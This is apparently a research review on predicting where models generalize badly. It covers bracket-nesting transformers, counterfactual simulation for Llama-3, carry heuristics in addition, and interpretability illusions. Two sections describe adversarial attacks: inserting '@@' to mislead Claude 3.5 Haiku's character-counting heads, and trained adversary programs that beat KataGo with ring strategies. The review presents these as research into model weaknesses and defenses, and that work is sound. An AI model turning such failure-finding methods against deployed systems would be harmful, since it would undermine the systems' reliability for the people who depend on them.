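| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knows how a model was trained, and has tested others trained the same way, can predict its rule better from those tests than from its internals. The internals become useful when the training settings are new.

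The second row weakens the interpretation of the heads. Its statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the positions, don't involve depth or violations, yet they predict the rule as well as the hierarchical heads do. Attention clearly carries information about the rule, but the predictions don't show that this is because the heads check for violations.

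### Ablating heads that predict nesting

If the heads help check nesting, removing them should make a model accept more of the test strings. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all the positions available to it. Models with violation-detecting heads did accept more strings that aren't nested. Models with sign-matching heads accepted fewer, so removing the attention pattern made them better at checking nesting. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern gave similar results, as did ablating one head at a time.

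A plausible reason is that every test string ends at depth zero, so a sign-matching head attends to the positions without violations and gets little information from the positions that reveal the mistake. Attention spread evenly across the string would include those positions. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning to check nesting or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings. They don't think the heads are leftovers, because weight decay makes the heads more common.

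However, the surprising result comes from sorting the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, whereas the predictions sort them by their behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings favour violations on unfamiliar ones, so the groups differ. When the researchers sorted heads by familiar behaviour, ablating either type tended to make nesting worse. Many of the heads behind the successful predictions may therefore help the model. The experiment shows that a pattern can accompany a rule and interfere with it, but this doesn't describe every head that the predictions used.

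Forcing the models to spread their attention evenly reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it substantially changed many models' behaviour on the test strings. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that these attention patterns hardly matter.

Li and colleagues suspect that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. A simpler explanation may also apply to some models. Counting is enough to classify every familiar string, so a network that checks both counts and nesting can lose the nesting check without making mistakes on those strings. Either way, an ablation that changes nothing on familiar inputs is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the ablated component.

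### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters, and the models differ essentially only in their random seeds. One training example is "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", which becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences these are always the same word, here "does".

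The two rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The main-clause rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, but they split into two clusters on sentences like this one.

The researchers looked in the first three layers for heads that, just before the model wrote the question, put more than 20% of their attention on the main-clause auxiliary. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Having one predicted, with 76% precision and 85% recall, that a model would follow the main-clause rule. That works out to about 45 of the 59 models with such a head following the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one.

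Ablating the heads changed the models' preference for the main-clause auxiliary by less than one percentage point on average and introduced no errors on familiar sentences. So the heads are associated with the rule, but the models could follow it without them.

It is also unclear what the head responds to. In familiar sentences the main-clause auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that responds to the first auxiliary would also qualify. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes the same difficulty with an imaginary model that translates English into Spanish. If every doctor in its training data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that activates for doctors looks the same as one that activates for men. Only the first would indicate that the model infers gender from profession. The correlation in the question-forming models is real, but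 researchers had to test many models on unfamiliar sentences to establish it, because they couldn't have deduced it from the head's behaviour on familiar ones.

### Is the model right about this prompt?

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of five tasks, they took an algorithm proposed in earlier research and used distributed alignment search on familiar prompts to find where the model stores the algorithm's key variable, V. They then tried to predict whether the model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt was correct.

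One task uses sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and a drink, and the model has to output the name that isn't repeated. V is the position of that name, first or second. Now suppose the names are those of Chinese poets, written in Chinese, and the model answers with the first one. The main method, counterfactual simulation, checks this answer as follows:

1. Save the activation that holds V during the run on the new prompt, x.
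2. Insert it into runs on k familiar prompts, b₁ to b_k, that the model answered correctly.
3. Use the algorithm to work out what each of these runs should now output. Since the model chose the first poet, a run about Mary and John should output "Mary", even if its original answer was "John".
4. Calculate the share of runs that do so.

In the notation for interchange interventions, with N for the network, the score is

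score(x) = (1/k) · (number of i for which N with V ← V(x), run on bᵢ, gives the predicted output).

If the score is high, the model probably produced its answer through the usual mechanism, so the method predicts that the answer is correct. This prediction doesn't require knowing the right answer to x. The method uses many familiar prompts with different names and wording so that the average mostly reflects the effect of V.

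Value probing takes less compute and needs no swaps at prediction time. It uses a linear classifier, trained on familiar prompts, to read the value of V from its activation. The score for a new prompt is the classifier's probability for the most likely value, max p(V = v). An activation that falls between "first" and "second" gets a low score, which suggests that the model hasn't computed V properly.

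Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to the tokens in its own answer. The other uses a correctness probe, a classifier trained on activations from right and wrong answers, usually taken at the last token of the prompt. Each task had two kinds of unfamiliar prompt, making ten shifts in all.

| Task | Variable | Changes to the prompt |
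| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the unrepeated name | its position | Chinese names; a story followed by a question |
| Decide whether a price is between two limits | whether it satisfies each limit | another currency; typing errors |
| Name a city's country | the country | another language; different example cities |
| Answer exam questions (MMLU) | position of the chosen option | options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on; an added option stating that A is correct |
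| Refuse to identify Harry Potter passages | whether to refuse | longer passages; a reworded request |

Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUC-ROC on eight of the ten shifts, and its average was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Here the AUC-ROC is the probability that a prompt the model got right receives a higher score than one it got wrong. The advantage varied considerably, as these six shifts show. The confidence column gives the best of four versions.

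| Change | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| City prompt in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Added exam option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Reworded Harry Potter request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Confidence worked well when the change was small and poorly when it was large. In one version of the city task, the prompt first gave two example cities from the same country. The model got 89% of the answers right with Vietnamese examples and 72% with Surinamese ones. The AUC-ROC of the best confidence score fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. Value probing was less reliable, with an AUC-ROC that ranged from 0.61 to 0.87 over the ten shifts.

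These comparisons change both the method and the part of the network it uses, so they don't isolate the benefit of causal variables. A more direct comparison uses the same correctness probe on the causal variable and at the last token, which are in different places in the name, price and city tasks. The probe on the causal variable did better on all six shifts, by 0.02 to 0.22. On the name task rewritten as a story, the last-token probe scored 0.44, worse than guessing and down from 0.82 on familiar prompts. The probe on the causal variable scored 0.67.

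The method helps less when researchers know little about the mechanism. On familiar MMLU questions, confidence scored 0.81 and counterfactual simulation 0.79. These questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism Huang and colleagues could use for all of them was how the model selects an option. A model that is wrong about international law can turn its choice into a letter as reliably as one that knows the answer.

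A more serious limitation is that counterfactual simulation can detect when a model stops using the algorithm it uses on familiar inputs, but not whether that algorithm is the intended rule. The bracket models illustrate this. Suppose a researcher has found that a model stores the total depth and uses it to decide whether to accept a string. Given `)(`, the model computes a total of zero and wrongly accepts. If the researcher copies this total into a run on `((()`, the model accepts again, as the counting algorithm predicts. The score is high because the model is still using its usual algorithm, even though that algorithm is a proxy.

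### Does an explanation have to be causal?

Li and colleagues compare their approach with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to a different tolerance for painkillers. A doctor could use such a link to predict a patient's response, even though dyeing the hair would not change that response. They take an instrumentalist view of explanation, in which a concept is useful if it helps predict what people can observe, even if it doesn't describe the real mechanism. On this view, a head can indicate that the model checks nesting even if the head plays no part in the check.

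Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal how it will behave. Their results support this for the problem they studied, which is following one model as its inputs change. A feature the model doesn't use can accompany correct answers on familiar prompts and stop doing so when the wording changes, as happened to the probe at the last token. Predicting a rule is a different problem. Li and colleagues compare all their models on the same familiar strings, so the sign only has to vary with the rule from model to model, and new test strings can't change what it was on the familiar ones.

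Their signs are instead vulnerable to a change in the kind of model. The AUC-ROC of the hierarchical heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 under new training settings, and nobody knows how well the heads would work in a much larger network. To establish the correlation, the researchers also needed hundreds of models that they could test on unfamiliar inputs. Developers of a large language model can't train 270 copies of it, but they can run swaps on the one they have if somebody can propose an algorithm to test.

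A variable that plays a causal role isn't necessarily a useful predictor either. Huang and colleagues found that places in the network with higher interchange intervention accuracy generally gave better predictions of correctness, but the relationship disappeared as that accuracy approached 1. In some early layers, swaps had exactly the predicted effect, but the variable was a poor guide to whether the model was right, probably because the model computes it easily on every prompt and makes its mistakes later.

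The kind of explanation needed also depends on its purpose. A reliable indicator is enough for choosing between finished models, but repairing a model requires knowing what the component does. A developer who strengthened sign-matching heads because they are associated with nesting might make the model worse at checking nesting.

Researchers have also combined the two approaches. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, studied image classifiers that have to recognise the same objects in different styles of picture. They extract a circuit for each class of object in each style, and compute the similarity S_ij between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another. The score of a model is

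(average of S_ij for i = j) − (average of S_ij for i ≠ j).

The score is high if the model uses much the same circuit for dogs in every style and a different one for other objects. Across 48 models, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on a style left out of training. Comparing activations instead gave a correlation of at most 0.58. The score is computed from circuits, which are meant to capture what the network uses, but the evidence that it predicts accuracy is a correlation across models. Those models combine four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation, so some of the correlation may reflect these differences, just as depth and weight decay predicted the rule in the bracket models.

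*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reports a similar result for image models without any causal analysis. It finds that models tend to fail on unfamiliar images when they compress their representations of each object too much.

### Predicting robustness in olympiad mathematics

All of these tasks are simple enough for researchers to know what a right mechanism might look like. In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which Štefánik and colleagues set up, entrants write programs that make similar predictions about olympiad problems. Each program has to output 0 if the model fails on most of the altered versions of a problem, and 1 otherwise. It may use the model's weights, activations and token probabilities.

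To produce the labels, the organisers need many altered versions of each problem with known answers, so mathematicians write each solution as a short program. For one problem about a triangle, the program takes the three side lengths and computes the answer in seven steps. New side lengths that satisfy certain conditions give a new problem, and the program computes its answer.

Other alterations reword the problem, rename its variables, move it to another setting, or add typing errors or irrelevant information. Experts also write versions that exploit unstated conventions or have no solution. In examples from Štefánik and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the triangle problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another problem from 60% to 30%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% to 10% when a problem was changed to have no solution,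 though recognising that a problem can't be solved is partly a separate skill. The organisers chose these examples to show large drops. Every figure is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per version. With so few, a fall from 60% to 30% could be chance.

The organisers leave out unclear cases, such as problems that a model solves only some of the time. This gives cleaner labels but makes the task easier than judging a model in ordinary use. They planned 150 training problems and 30 unpublished problems for the final test, each with at least eight models, which gives about 240 test cases. Even if these cases were all independent, an accuracy of 65% would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

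Entrants might also succeed without finding out how a model solves a problem. According to Štefánik and colleagues, the public examples cover every type of model in the final test. A program could learn that one model is usually robust and another usually isn't, then base its predictions on which model it recognises. This would be like predicting a bracket model's rule from its depth and weight decay. The organisers plan to report accuracy for each model separately, which will help detect this if each model has both robust and fragile cases.

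The organisers' confidence-based classifier scored 69%, while their probe scored 58%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. Neither of these baselines uses a causal variable. To apply counterfactual simulation here, someone would first have to find an intermediate quantity that the model computes the same way across many olympiad problems.

A probe's small advantage needs careful interpretation even with far more data. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses 144,000 written solutions to maths problems at each of two model sizes. It counts a probe as using information from the activations only if the probe's advantage exceeds a set margin, and treats a smaller advantage as a failure even when it is statistically clear.

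Štefánik and colleagues closed submissions on 25 October 2026 and scheduled a workshop for 11 December. They planned to publish the final leaderboard by 1 December, but as of 5 December no results appear to be public.

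## Where will a given heuristic break?

Entrants in Štefánik and colleagues' competition have to predict failures without knowing how the model solves a problem. Someone who knows the rule a model follows can work out the disagreement set without running the model. Addition is a good first example because the derivation takes only a few lines.

### A carry from too far away

Suppose a model writes the answer to a sum from left to right, as language models do. Before writing a digit, it has to determine whether a carry arrives from the right. A carry arrives if the next pair of digits to the right adds up to 10 or more. None arrives if the pair adds up to 8 or less, since a carry from further right can raise the total only to 9. If the pair adds up to exactly 9, it passes on a carry only if it receives one, so the intended rule is to keep moving right until some pair doesn't add up to 9.

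Now suppose the model checks only k pairs, and assumes that no carry arrives if they all add up to 9. It writes a wrong digit exactly when all k pairs add up to 9 and a carry enters the lowest of them from below. Of the 100 combinations of two digits, 10 add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more. On random numbers, then, k pairs in a row all add up to 9 with probability 10^−k. Far from the right-hand end, the probability c that a carry enters from below satisfies c = 0.45 + 0.1c, so c = 0.5. The error rate per digit is about

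0.5 × 10^−k.

With k = 3, the model gets 99.95% of digits right, but it always fails on 999999 + 1. The last four digits of its answer are correct because each has at most three digit pairs to its right. For every higher digit, the nearest three pairs to the right each add up to 9, so the model assumes no carry and answers 990,000 instead of 1,000,000.

On random six-digit numbers, this model gets about one sum in 740 wrong, so about a quarter of 1,000-sum test sets would contain no failures. Each further pair that a model checks makes failures ten times rarer in random tests, but someone who knows the rule needs only one more 9 to construct a failure.

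The value of k doesn't fully determine which sums fail. A model that assumes a carry in the open cases gets 999999 + 1 right and 999999 + 0 wrong, one that assumes no carry does the reverse, and one that guesses at random fails about half the time on both kinds of sum. The overall error rate is nearly the same for all three models.

### Small transformers that add

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found a rule of this kind in a one-layer transformer with three attention heads. They trained it to add five-digit numbers, with each digit as a separate token. For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head handles the two digits in the same column. Another determines whether the next pair to the right adds up to less than 9, exactly 9 or more than 9, and the third determines whether the pair after that produces a carry. This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations,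 and Quirke and Barez suggest, but did not test, that the MLP stores the right digit for each.

So k = 2 for these digits. The model can add 45 and 55, where the carry passes through one pair of digits that sums to 9, but it has trouble with 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two. Quirke and Barez report predicting this failure from their analysis and then confirming it by experiment. A version for longer numbers had the same trouble with 999,999,999 + 1.

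Quirke and Barez found that, at the end of training, questions involving a pair of digits that adds up to 9 had the lowest average loss of the three types they compared. This fits poorly with a high loss on long carries, but they call the averages uninformative because the training data contained very different numbers of each type.

A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), describes the one-layer model's failure differently. In its example, the model answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001. A model that checks one pair would give that answer, while one that checks two would give 0001. But the follow-up also reports 99% accuracy for the one-layer model, which fits checking two pairs better. Checking two gives almost 99% on random five-digit sums, and checking one gives only 83%. The two papers agree on which kind of sum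 fails, but not on how many pairs the model checks, which determines the exact wrong answer.

Training the one-layer model on more long carries didn't solve the problem. The original training data already contained extra examples of them, and adding more sped up training without lowering the final loss. Adding attention heads didn't help either, nor did adding a token that gave the model another step before answering. The smallest network that clearly did better had two layers with three heads each.

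Quirke and colleagues then trained 46 models, nearly all with two or more layers, on addition, subtraction or both. They altered 60% of the training data to include more difficult cases, for instance by changing digits so that more pairs added up to 9. Of these models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes on a million test questions. The method they attribute to the accurate models gives each pair of digits one of three values: 1 if it produces a carry, 0 if it doesn't, and U (uncertain) if it adds up to 9. The model combines a value X with the value Y to its right by the rule

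combine(X, Y) = Y if X = U, and X otherwise.

The units pair is never uncertain because nothing enters it from below, so combining all the values down to the units always gives 0 or 1. This is the intended rule, with no limit on k.

Accuracy alone is weak evidence for this. A model for 13-digit numbers that checked only six pairs would make about three mistakes on a million random sums, so it would also meet the standard. Accurate models also solve 555555555 + 444444448, where the carry passes through eight pairs, which is stronger evidence. In four models, the researchers used activation patching to change only the carry that decides the answer. This changed exactly the digits that depend on that carry, while patches that left the carry the same had no such effect. In one five-digit model, keeping 48 of 152 components preserved 94% of the accuracy, while keeping 48 random ones preserved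 none. The researchers haven't shown how the models pick out the pair that decides the carry.

### How far ahead do language models look?

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that language models doing addition check just one pair of digits and guess when it adds up to 9. The experiments used Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are now old and small. Mistral and Gemma write one digit at a time, so they must commit to the hundreds digit of a three-digit answer before writing the rest. The paper tests them on 100 sums of each of five types.

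| Tens pair | Carry from units | Example | Mistral, first digit | Gemma, first digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 9 | no | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| below 9 | yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| above 9 | no | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| exactly 9 | yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| exactly 9 | no | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where the rule predicts them, but there are fewer than it predicts. A model that ignored the units couldn't distinguish the last two types, so however it guessed, its accuracies on them would add up to about 100%, such as 50% on each or 0% on one and 100% on the other. Mistral's add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, so the units pair must influence the first digit, though not reliably. The probe results are consistent with this. When the models were about to write the hundreds digit, a linear probe could read the units digit of the answer at most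 24% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a one-pair rule would get 97.4% of first digits right, close to what they measured. But their calculation treats all 19 sums of two digits as equally common. Random pairs of digits add up to 9 a tenth of the time, so the prediction should be 95%. With one worked example in the prompt, Mistral scored 97.5% and Gemma 98.0%, which again suggests that both models do somewhat better than the rule.

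Carries are harder to predict when more numbers are added together. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to 3, so if the column's digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9, the next carry depends on the incoming one.

| Numbers added | Predicted from the rule | Mistral | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 92.8% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 70.8% | 83.9% |

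A model that checks only one column can do better than the prediction, which Baeumel and colleagues treat as an upper bound, because it can choose the more likely outcome instead of guessing at random. With four random numbers, the units column produces a carry of 1 or 2 about 91% of the time, and a model that always chose the more likely outcome would get the hundreds digit right about 95% of the time. The falling accuracy is therefore consistent with limited lookahead but doesn't show how far ahead the model looks, and unfamiliarity with long sums could also contribute.

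Where a heuristic breaks also depends on how the model divides numbers into tokens. Llama-3 can write three digits as one token, and it made no mistakes on the two types of sum that were difficult for the other models. With six-digit numbers, though, it has to write the first three digits before the last three, and its accuracy dropped sharply when a carry started in the tens and passed through hundreds digits that added up to 9.

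### Misleading a model that counts characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) built inputs that make Claude 3.5 Haiku fail, based on what particular attention heads attend to. They studied how the model continues text with a fixed line width. It has to start a new line when the next word won't fit, but it receives only tokens, which don't come with a count of their characters.

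Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. The estimate is roughly the number of tokens times four, with a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Later heads compare the estimate with the width of earlier lines, and the model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that holds the count, they could change whether the model broke the line.

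The counting heads start from the previous line break. To find out how they might go wrong, researchers looked at what the same heads do in other kinds of text. In git diffs, which list changes to computer code, some of the heads also attended to the marker `@@`. Counting from the marker makes sense in a diff, because code can follow it on the same line. The marker has no such meaning in ordinary prose, so it might cause the heads to miscount there.

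They then put `@@` into a passage about chemical elements without changing the length of the line. The correct continuation was a line break, because "aluminum" wouldn't fit, and the model had originally given the line break a probability of 0.79. Inserting `@@` split the heads' attention between `@@` and the previous line break, and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

To check whether any odd insertion would have the same effect, Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break but left it as the top prediction. The few with a much larger effect were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as `>>` and `}}`. The size of the effect correlated with how much a sequence drew the counting heads' attention away.

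Code symbols might also make a line break less likely by suggesting that something other than prose will follow. A second experiment makes it less likely that this is the whole explanation. When the researchers directly asked the model which of two texts was shorter, `@@` also misled it, whichever option came first. If the text after the marker was longer than the other option, the model chose the other option, as expected if it starts measuring at `@@`. Restoring the heads' original attention while leaving the marker in place would be a more direct test.

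Knowing the heads gave the researchers a good candidate, but not the full disagreement set. They still had to search other kinds of text for what distracts the heads, and test 180 sequences to see which ones matter.

### Beating a Go program from the outside

Researchers can also find failures without knowing anything about the mechanism. In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move.

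In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. KataGo played without search at first, and the adversary learned to make it end the game too early and lose under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule and repeated the training.

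This time, the adversary learned to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, yet amateurs can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but the search found a weakness that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited in years of use by enthusiasts and professionals. Predicting a failure from a known mechanism takes less computation, but someone has to find the mechanism first.

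KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. After that, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version at 32 visits. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that further training of the adversary could overcome this defence. They also tried their own defence, alternately training KataGo and the adversary against each other for nine rounds. The table includes a result from Wang and colleagues for the May 2023 version.

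| Version of KataGo | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No special training, 2022 | original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on rings, May 2023 | retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on rings, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on rings, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | ring from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
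| Nine rounds | ring from a separate adversary | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The ring attacks differ in the ring's size and location and in the shape of the stones inside it. People find these differences minor and can defend against all of them about equally well. The networks learned to defend against the rings they had trained on, but not against new ones. The separate adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the computation used for the version it beat.

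Training made KataGo harder to beat, especially with a lot of search, but every version tested still had the weakness, including the newest, from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, and ring attacks still worked. They suspect the problem comes from learning only by self-play.

The evidence about the mechanism is limited. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ only by the stone that completes the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (groups of activations) differed strongly. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results identify channels to investigate, but they don't explain what the network computes there or why it gets rings wrong. If researchers understood that computation, they might be able to derive the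 full range of dangerous positions, as they can with carries, instead of discovering them one adversary at a time.

### Do approximations fail gradually?

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fitted approximation gets worse continuously as inputs move away from the training data, with no signal that this is happening. It also argues that a system that executes an explicit structure, such as a formula or a program, fails in the same way everywhere if that structure is wrong, and that people can find the fault by inspecting it.

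Rocha and colleagues trained small networks to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a network made of straight-line pieces roughly follows the line 6x − 9, so its error is about (x − 3)², which is 1 at x = 4 and 9 at x = 6. They also describe exceptions. Such a network can extend the absolute value of x perfectly, because that function consists of straight lines. Networks with bounded or normalised outputs tend towards a constant instead of diverging.

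The three-pair carry rule doesn't fit the second half. It is an explicit structure and it is wrong, but it gets 99.95% of digits right. Its failure is uniform only in that the same sums fail every time for the same reason. The failure even looks gradual when measured by average accuracy, because longer numbers contain more places where a long carry can occur. The rule gets 0.1% of random six-digit sums wrong, 0.8% of 20-digit sums and about 4% of 100-digit sums.

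A falling accuracy curve can't show which kind of failure has occurred. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports on transformers trained to add numbers of up to five digits. One of the best was right on 97.2% of 15-digit sums but only 21.3% of 20-digit sums. In a similar model, almost all the errors on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them in a row. But nearly all random 20-digit sums have at least three carries, and having more made no further difference, so this pattern doesn't show that a specific rule broke down.

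Jelassi and colleagues trained a model to multiply, mostly on numbers of up to five digits, and added a few examples with longer numbers. When the longer numbers all had an even number of digits, the model learned to multiply only even-length numbers. The odd lengths lie between lengths that it handles well, so distance from the training data doesn't explain these failures. It also doesn't explain why Mistral is more reliable on 252 + 163 than on 256 + 142.

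The claim that approximations fail without a signal holds up better, at least for a model's outputs. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. There can be a signal inside the network, as in the line-breaking task, where the counting heads' attention shifted along with the predictions. But explicit structures can also fail without a signal in their outputs, since a program with the three-pair rule would print 990,000 without any warning.

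## When does mechanistic evidence itself mislead?

Working out where a carry rule fails helps only if the model follows that rule. Researchers check an explanation by comparing it with the model, usually on familiar inputs, so they can miss inputs where the two differ. Let e be the function the explanation describes and g the function the model computes. If e agrees with g on nearly all familiar inputs but not on all inputs, e is a proxy for g, just as g may be a proxy for the intended rule f.

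### Simplified copies of a bracket model

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of error in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by turning explanations into models they could run. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on 200,000 strings containing 20 types of bracket nested at most 10 deep. The models had to predict the type of the next closing bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open. The first layer seems to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses it to attend to the right bracket.

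A head's attention weights come from comparing two kinds of vector: a query for the current position and a key for each position it can attend to. Researchers often study simplified versions of these vectors because the originals have too many dimensions to plot. Friedman and colleagues put three simplifications back into the second layer and ran the result:

- They kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most.
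- They sorted the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all the attention to the position with the highest score.

They fitted the first two to 1,000 training strings, while the third doesn't depend on data.

A simplified model with only four directions made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. A version with eight directions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Another version, which put all its attention on one position, matched the original everywhere except on deeply nested strings, where the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better.

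These errors would mislead a researcher in opposite directions. The four-direction version makes the model appear to have learned a proxy that fails on new structures, when the model handles them well. The one-position version hides real failures, because the original head sometimes attends most to the right bracket but still fails because it also attends to others.

Directions with high variance on training strings may not be the ones that matter on new strings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors keep coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions. Fitting the simplification to more varied strings might help, but a feature can vary little and still be important.

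They found a similar problem in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. One head helped copy words from earlier in the text. Simplifying it reduced agreement with the original on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

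### A direction that matters only after an edit

Explanations based on swapping activations can fail in another way. Distributed alignment search can find a direction that passes its test but plays no part in the network's normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that simply copies a number x. It computes three activations,

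h = (x, 0, x),

and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first activation, h₁, has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, is dormant: it could affect the output, but it is zero for every input. Only h₃ carries the number through.

Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve h₃ at all, and swap it from a run on x = 5 into a run on x = 1:

- Before the swap, h = (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1.
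- After the swap, h = (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

The two runs differ along v only because h₁ differs. The swap spreads that difference equally over h₁ and h₂. This makes h₂ non-zero, which activates a path the network never uses. The swap works for every pair of numbers, so v would get a perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences in which John gives a drink to Mary. They searched for a direction that stores whether the correct name comes first or second, once in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task and once in the residual stream just after it. In the table, closing 100% of the gap means the average difference between the two names' logits falls to zero.

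| What the swap replaces | Gap closed | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output weights cancel out. (For the residual stream, it is the part that doesn't affect three name-copying heads.) Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on this part, and swapping the whole layer has no such effect, as one would expect if swapping along the direction activates a dormant path. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which is good evidence that finding such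 a direction doesn't show what the layer has learned.

### Does the test reject good explanations too?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, answered this argument in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to h₃, the activation that does carry the number. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test also rejects the correct explanation.

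This result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap using a vector of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the drop larger, but here it removes the drop. Rescaling doesn't fix the test, because what remains of the misleading direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 then also gives 5. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction's 1.8. The test therefore can't identify the right direction in this small network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions instead of one.

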